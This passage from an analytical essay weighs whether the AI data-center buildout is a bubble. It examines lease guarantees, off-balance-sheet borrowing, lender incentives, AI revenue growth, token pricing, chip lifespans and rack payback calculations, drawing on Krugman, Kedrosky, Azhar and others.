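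S&P counted the guarantee as zero debt because an outside appraisal valued the campus at far more than the guaranteed amount. That treatment is reasonable while AI companies are competing for space. But Meta would be most likely to leave after demand for AI computing had dropped, when the campus would probably be worth much less. The guarantee could therefore become expensive in the conditions Kedrosky is worried about.

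### Payments for leaving early

Kedrosky also told Krugman that some of these contracts require a tenant that leaves early to pay the present value of all the remaining rent. Private credit firms had told him openly that they didn't mind tenants leaving early, because they would get their money back sooner and could finance more construction. He called this "a perverse incentive in the system to make bad loans".

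When a tenant leaves a lease early, whether the lender gains depends on the discount rate the contract uses to convert the remaining rent into a payment today. For example, if a lease has ten years left at $100 million a year and the lender can earn 7% elsewhere, the remaining rent is worth about $702 million to the lender. If the contract also uses 7%, the lender breaks even. If it uses 4%, the tenant owes $811 million and the lender gains $109 million.

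A lender with terms like those would have little reason to check whether a data center was needed. But it would have no incentive to pick bad projects, because it also does well if the tenant stays, and it would be indifferent only if the tenant could pay. Hyperion's bondholders have more reason to care about the project than the lenders Kedrosky described. Meta's payment there depends on the value of the campus and has a cap, so the bondholders could lose money if that value fell far enough.

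### How much the companies are borrowing

Hyperion became a model for other deals. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doubled their lease commitments in 2025 to $969 billion, more than two-thirds of which was not yet on their balance sheets, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). American accounting rules let a company keep a lease renewal off its balance sheet until it is "reasonably certain" and a guarantee until a payment is "probable". In February 2026 Moody's said the resulting disclosures might be incomplete and it was prepared to add the missing debt when rating the companies.

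In March, economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, called such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains that the arrangements replace a large upfront payment with years of rent, while private credit funds and insurers hold the debt. Banks also lend to the vehicles, so trouble at a vehicle could spread to the banks. The companies borrowed openly too, issuing more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

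On November 26 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. That is a little under two-fifths of the more than $800 billion of capex projected for the five biggest spenders. The comparison is rough, because the Bank's list of hyperscalers also includes SpaceX and some of the bonds may replace old debt, but it suggests that cash flow still pays for more of the buildout than bonds do.

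The Bank also put the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure measures exposure, not expected losses, since it includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Alphabet alone had $1.08 trillion of commitments at the end of September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

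The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to others. Kedrosky had raised the same concern a year earlier, and it goes against Bivens's view in early 2026 that there was little sign of financial fragility. But the Bank did not predict a crisis, and it judged that the British financial system had been resilient through the autumn's market swings.

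### Oracle and CoreWeave

The bullish argument applies only to the four richest companies building data centers. Oracle's credit rating was only two notches above junk in February 2026, and the company had already faced an investor revolt over its debts. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has no large older business to fall back on.

A credit default swap pays out if a company defaults, so its price is one measure of how risky lenders consider that company. Krugman (2026) reports in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that these prices have risen sharply for several AI companies since the summer. CoreWeave's is by far the highest, and Oracle is among the others showing strain. Both companies will probably pay more for new loans as a result, though the price of a swap is not itself an interest rate. The BIS economists found that an earlier, smaller rise was steepest for companies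 with lower credit ratings, and that it reflected the amount of new debt as well as doubts about the projects.

Oracle and Meta differ less clearly in how they borrow than Capacity suggests. It says Oracle keeps debt on its own books while Meta puts it in separate financing vehicles, but a Michigan campus that Clifford Chance worked on was financed on the basis of an Oracle lease. Lenders to that project ultimately depend on a tenant with much weaker credit than Meta.

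### Krugman's prediction and the autumn markets

In his October 29, 2026 post, Krugman predicted that the investment boom Van Nieuwerburgh had forecast "will not happen". He expected financing to fall short because the buildout had outgrown the companies' own earnings and lenders were losing confidence that AI would be profitable. He also expected local opposition to block many of the sites. New York had introduced a one-year moratorium on large data centers, and New Mexico officials had repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to supply an Oracle project.

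Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the same day, as investors reacted to its negative cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Its cloud revenue had just doubled to $31 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), so shareholders sold because of the spending, despite strong sales. Stocks fell again in November, when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week mid-month, though prices later partly recovered.

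That same week, on November 19, the AI company Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below $83 within days, but Fortune put them about 45% above that price on December 4. Anthropic buys computing power, so some of the money will probably go to the companies that own data centers. By Bivens's reasoning, selling shares is also safer than borrowing, because shareholders can lose everything without setting off a chain of defaults.

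So far, Krugman's prediction looks more accurate for weak borrowers than for strong ones. Investors were still willing to put tens of billions of dollars into Alphabet and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, and the Bank of England expects AI companies' financing needs to grow again in 2027. A shortage of money would probably affect CoreWeave and Oracle first. Krugman expects a marked slowdown, not a complete stop, and thinks it would help the economy because companies would waste less before the boom ended. That is consistent with Kedrosky's view that easy credit encourages overbuilding. If lenders become more cautious soon enough, the bubble could be smaller than Kedrosky fears.

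## Whether demand will pay for the chips before they wear out

In October 2025, companies were spending far more on AI than their customers were paying for it. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that AI data centers would cost about $400 billion that year, nearly seven times the roughly $60 billion he expected in AI revenue. Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, compared this with ratios of about four for telecom companies in the dot-com years and two for the railroads of the 1870s.

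The ratio is only a rough guide, because a server bought in 2025 should earn money for several years. A company that spends $400 and then takes in $100 a year for five years recovers more than it spent, before running costs, even though its first-year ratio is four. Whether the investment is profitable depends on how fast revenue grows and how long the chips last.

Two weeks after publishing an interview with Kedrosky, Thompson listed the gap as one of five warning signs of a bubble. Another was that the startup Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion without a product. But the agreement that AI was a bubble also made him suspicious. The chairman of OpenAI and the founder of Amazon were both calling it one while investors kept buying. Thompson thought there was a strong case that this was not a repeat of the dot-com era.

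Azhar did not conclude from his own ratio that AI was a bubble. Fortune (2025) describes his test, which has five gauges: strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, valuations and the quality of funding. He thinks a boom can be healthy with one gauge in the red, but that three are a sign of trouble.

### Why Thompson changed his mind

By March 2026, Thompson was no longer sure that AI was a bubble, because of AI agents. An agent works through a long task by itself, making a plan, using a tool, reading the result and planning again. Thompson points out that every step uses tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill their work. A chatbot that answers one question uses far fewer. Programmers were early customers partly because a computer can test code. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* explains that an agent can run the program it has written,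 find that it fails and try again without involving anyone.

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion in mid-February, according to the analyst Evans (2026), to $30 billion about two months later, according to an article reposted by Ubiratã Online. OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue every week. The payments company Stripe said that AI companies were increasing their revenue faster than any earlier generation of businesses it had seen.

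Kedrosky still called AI a bubble when Thompson interviewed him that month. His reasons for discounting the revenue, some of which he had given Krugman in December 2025, should each be tested separately.

### Revenue after the coding boom

One reply, which Thompson summarizes as a "sugar high", is that revenue will grow much more slowly once most software engineers have adopted the new tools. Kedrosky had made a related argument in December, when he told Krugman that training new models took up about 60% of data center work and ordinary consumers only 5% or 6%, with coding making up much of the rest. Most people will never write software, so he could not see who would provide the next wave of demand.

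Azhar has since tallied what customers worldwide spend on AI. He gave the first results to Krugman in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026) and updated them in November in *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026).

| Azhar's estimate | Revenue over 12 months | Annualized revenue at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2025, as forecast that October | $60 billion | Not given |
| Year to May 2026 | $90 billion | $150 billion |
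| Year to October 2026 | $188 billion | $345 billion |

The October rate was 4.2 times that of a year earlier, or about 43% growth per quarter. Any sugar high had not worn off seven months after Kedrosky's warning. The five biggest spenders' projected capex for 2026, a little over $800 billion, is 4.3 times Azhar's revenue figure for the past year and 2.3 times the annualized figure. That capex also covers things other than AI, so the comparison with the earlier ratio of seven is loose, but the ratio has fallen a great deal even though spending has doubled.

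OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about a third of Azhar's $345 billion. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $17 billion, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four and adding OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September gives roughly $118 billion. The rest of Azhar's estimate is harder to check because it must come from other companies, many of which don't report AI sales separately.

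Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's fell from 147% a quarter to 45%. Azhar considers the first figure the anomaly, and 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's slowdown is more serious. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. In October it had expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

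OpenAI's trouble is weak evidence for the sugar high. People close to the company mostly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Huxiu reports that the model took 5.9% of spending on APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. That looks more like customers choosing a competitor than programmers having bought all they need. Still, OpenAI's trouble shows how quickly a company's growth can stop, which matters to anyone who has built a data center for it.

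The better evidence for Kedrosky's view is that many customers don't yet know what they are getting for their money. Azhar told Krugman that he had talked to executives at about 30 finance businesses in New York. All of them planned to spend more on AI the following year, but none could yet point to an improvement of even 0.1% in their business. Companies can afford to experiment for a while, but they can also stop. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* similarly suggests that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is practically free.

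### Circular financing and hoarding

Kedrosky also told Krugman that the industry creates "the impression of much more demand than there is" through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia, for example, puts money into a company on condition that the company uses Nvidia's chips. He thought Nvidia was trying to shut out competing chips and that the inflated sales were a side effect, and he did not accuse anyone of fraud.

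The telecom boom is a bad precedent. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to new network operators, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment, and these sales looked real until the operators defaulted.

This objection is strong against figures for chip orders but weak against Azhar's revenue count. If a customer pays OpenAI $1 and OpenAI pays Microsoft 60 cents of it for servers, Azhar counts $1, not $1.60. The count also excludes Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, because an investment isn't a sale to a customer.

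But some of the money that data center owners receive comes from investors in AI companies rather than from those companies' customers. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments in 2025, when its revenue was around $20 billion. It also repeats a Goldman Sachs figure, cited in The American Prospect, that outside funding covered 75% of OpenAI's operating costs. By December 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash over the year, 80% more than planned and about a quarter of Azhar's figure for worldwide revenue over the latest 12 months. A data center renting to OpenAI can therefore be full and paid on time while investors cover much of the bill. Some investors are becoming reluctant. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and, according to Huxiu,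 had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

Kedrosky argues that companies hoard land, power and chips, reserving more than they need because they fear being unable to get them later. He described speculators buying sites with access to electricity, hoping a data center developer will turn up, and a utility trying to get rid of 700 megawatts it had secured for data centers that never came.

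Azhar draws the opposite conclusion from the same sort of behavior. In an undated essay on his site, he argues that nobody hoards six-year-old chips unless there is paying work for them. That doesn't quite follow, since people also hoard during a shortage when they expect it to get worse. Evidence that the chips are busy would be more convincing. The article on Ubiratã Online provides some from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic limited customers' use of its coding tools at peak hours and OpenAI closed its video app to free up computing power. A company with idle chips would have done neither. Hoarding therefore explains little about chips already installed, though it could explain a good deal more about land, power and orders for future delivery.

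### Cheaper labor and cheaper tokens

Some optimists start from the world's total wage bill, which Kedrosky puts at about $35 trillion, and suppose that AI will take 10% of it, or $3.5 trillion a year. Kedrosky calls this naive because AI would bring down the price of the work it took over. If a company pays an accountant $100 for a task and an AI system does it for $10, the AI company receives $10 and its customer keeps the other $90. At those prices, AI companies would receive $350 billion a year for doing a tenth of the world's work.

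He is right about the method. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) documents a very fast fall in the price of AI output. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. The Jevons paradox is that people may spend more in total on something after it becomes cheaper, because they use so much more of it. Dubach argues that this hasn't happened by itself with AI tokens. When volume rises 18-fold in a year and the price falls 18-fold, revenue doesn't change.

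Yet total revenue has more than quadrupled in a year. One explanation is that prices fall fastest for a fixed level of ability. Last year's best model becomes cheap, and customers with difficult work pay for this year's. Azhar saw this on a visit to Chinese AI companies, whose programmers were using Anthropic's Claude although their own models cost less. The labs can keep prices up as long as new models are clearly better. But a new model may be obsolete within a couple of years, and Azhar told Krugman he did not know how the labs could sustain that pace if each model cost ten times as much as the last.

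Kedrosky doubted that models would keep getting much better outside software. He told Krugman that a small mistake in code breaks the program, which gives a clear signal for training, whereas two versions of an English sentence may be equally good. Events in 2026 have made his doubts outdated. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins that showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests, according to the company's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026).

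Mathematics partly fits Kedrosky's explanation, since a proof checker gives as clear a signal as a broken program. Protein design fits it less well. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes result for 88 hours, and research on that scale could keep a lot of chips busy if enough customers were willing to pay for it. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026), published on November 17, he wrote that events had largely matched his expectations, but acknowledged that he had failed to foresee how closely AI would become tied to government. His record on the technology is worse than this assessment suggests.

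### How long a chip lasts

Even strong demand won't make an investment in chips pay off if they wear out too soon. Kedrosky told Krugman that heat destroys many chips before newer ones make them obsolete, which is the more common worry. Training a model runs a chip at full capacity day and night, while answering users' questions is lighter, more irregular work. He compared the two to racing a car for 50 hours and driving it to church for 50 hours. He put the mean time between failures at about two and a half years, and said operators of a cluster of 10,000 to 20,000 chips should expect to lose one every three or four hours.

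Those two figures don't agree. If 10,000 chips produce one failure every three hours, each runs for an average of 30,000 hours before it fails. The range is:

10,000 chips × 3 hours = 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years

20,000 chips × 4 hours = 80,000 hours, or 9.1 years

If chips last two and a half years on average and fail at a steady rate, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every 2.2 hours, and a cluster of 20,000 one every 1.1 hours. Kedrosky says that many chips fail early and the survivors last a long time. If so, failures in a new cluster would make the average life look shorter than it is.

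Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours. That is so close to Kedrosky's second figure that he may have had it in mind. But only about half of the interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory, and the rest had causes such as software bugs and network faults. At that rate of chip and memory faults, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, which implies an average life of around 11 years. Some of those chips probably went back to work after a restart or repair. The data come from one early cluster and don't show how chips behave in their fourth or fifth year, but they give little support to an average life of two and a half years.

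Obsolescence is the more serious limit. A working chip is worth running only while it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Technology companies typically assume a life of about five years in their accounts, but Thompson said in October 2025 that most analysts expected the companies to replace their most advanced chips after two or three.

The evidence from 2026 favors the longer estimate so far. Ubiratã Online's article says that an Nvidia chip released in 2022 cost more in the spring of 2026 than it had three years earlier. If Azhar is right that companies are keeping six-year-old chips, some chips have already outlasted the lifespan assumed in accounting. Carpinelli and colleagues add that owners can move older chips to less demanding work. But when a chip's price rises as it ages, that is a sign of scarcity. If supply catches up, customers will probably drop the oldest and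 least efficient chips first.

### What a full data center earns

Carpinelli and colleagues cite Krugman's interview with Kedrosky when they discuss short chip lives, and they answer that the chips pay for themselves quickly enough for this not to matter much. Their example is a rack (a cabinet of servers) holding 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and land, building, power and cooling bring the total to $4.5 million. Running it costs $190,000 a year. In October 2025 cloud companies were charging between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. At the lowest of those prices:

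$4.5 million ÷ ($6.62 million − $0.19 million) = 0.7 years

The economists round this up to about a year to allow for costs they could not measure.

The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. It uses on-demand prices, although large customers sign long contracts at a discount, and it assumes every chip is rented out for every hour of the year. If the average customer instead pays half the list price and the rack is busy 60% of the time, the rack earns about $1.8 million a year after running costs. Payback then takes two and a half years, which is Kedrosky's figure for the average life of a chip. Interest, staff and cloud management software would lengthen it further.

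Spending across the industry also suggests that a one-year payback is too optimistic. If it were typical, yearly AI revenue would soon catch up with capex, but Azhar's figure of $188 billion is less than half of the $400 billion that companies spent in 2025 alone. Some of that capacity opened late, and companies like Meta use much of theirs for their own products, but these two factors would have to explain a gap of more than $200 billion.

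Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers already operating. This is good evidence that companies have not yet built ahead of paying customers, as the telecom companies did. It is weaker evidence about the whole life of the chips, because the yearly cost depends on how long they last. For the Bank of Italy economists' rack, in a building that lasts 20 years, the yearly cost before interest is about $0.77 million if the chips last six years and $1.27 million if they last three. If Warren and Gildea's estimate assumed six years but the chips lasted only three, coverage would fall from 143% to about 86%, and the data centers would be losing money even though they were full.

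Gildea also studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. This supports Kedrosky better than his own short list of famous disasters. But it also contradicts his claim to Thompson that an AI boom without a crash would be the first in modern economic history, since about 50 of the booms did not end in a crash.

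The chips now on order will be harder to pay for than those already running. Warren and Gildea calculate that infrastructure revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. That is about 13% a quarter, far below the 43% that Azhar measured for AI revenue as a whole, so growth could slow a great deal and still cover the cost. But revenue would have to reach about 2.7 times its present level in two years, and then stay high enough to pay for chips installed in 2028 until they wear out. Companies can still cancel orders for chips that Nvidia has not delivered, which would reduce the overbuilding at Nvidia's expense.
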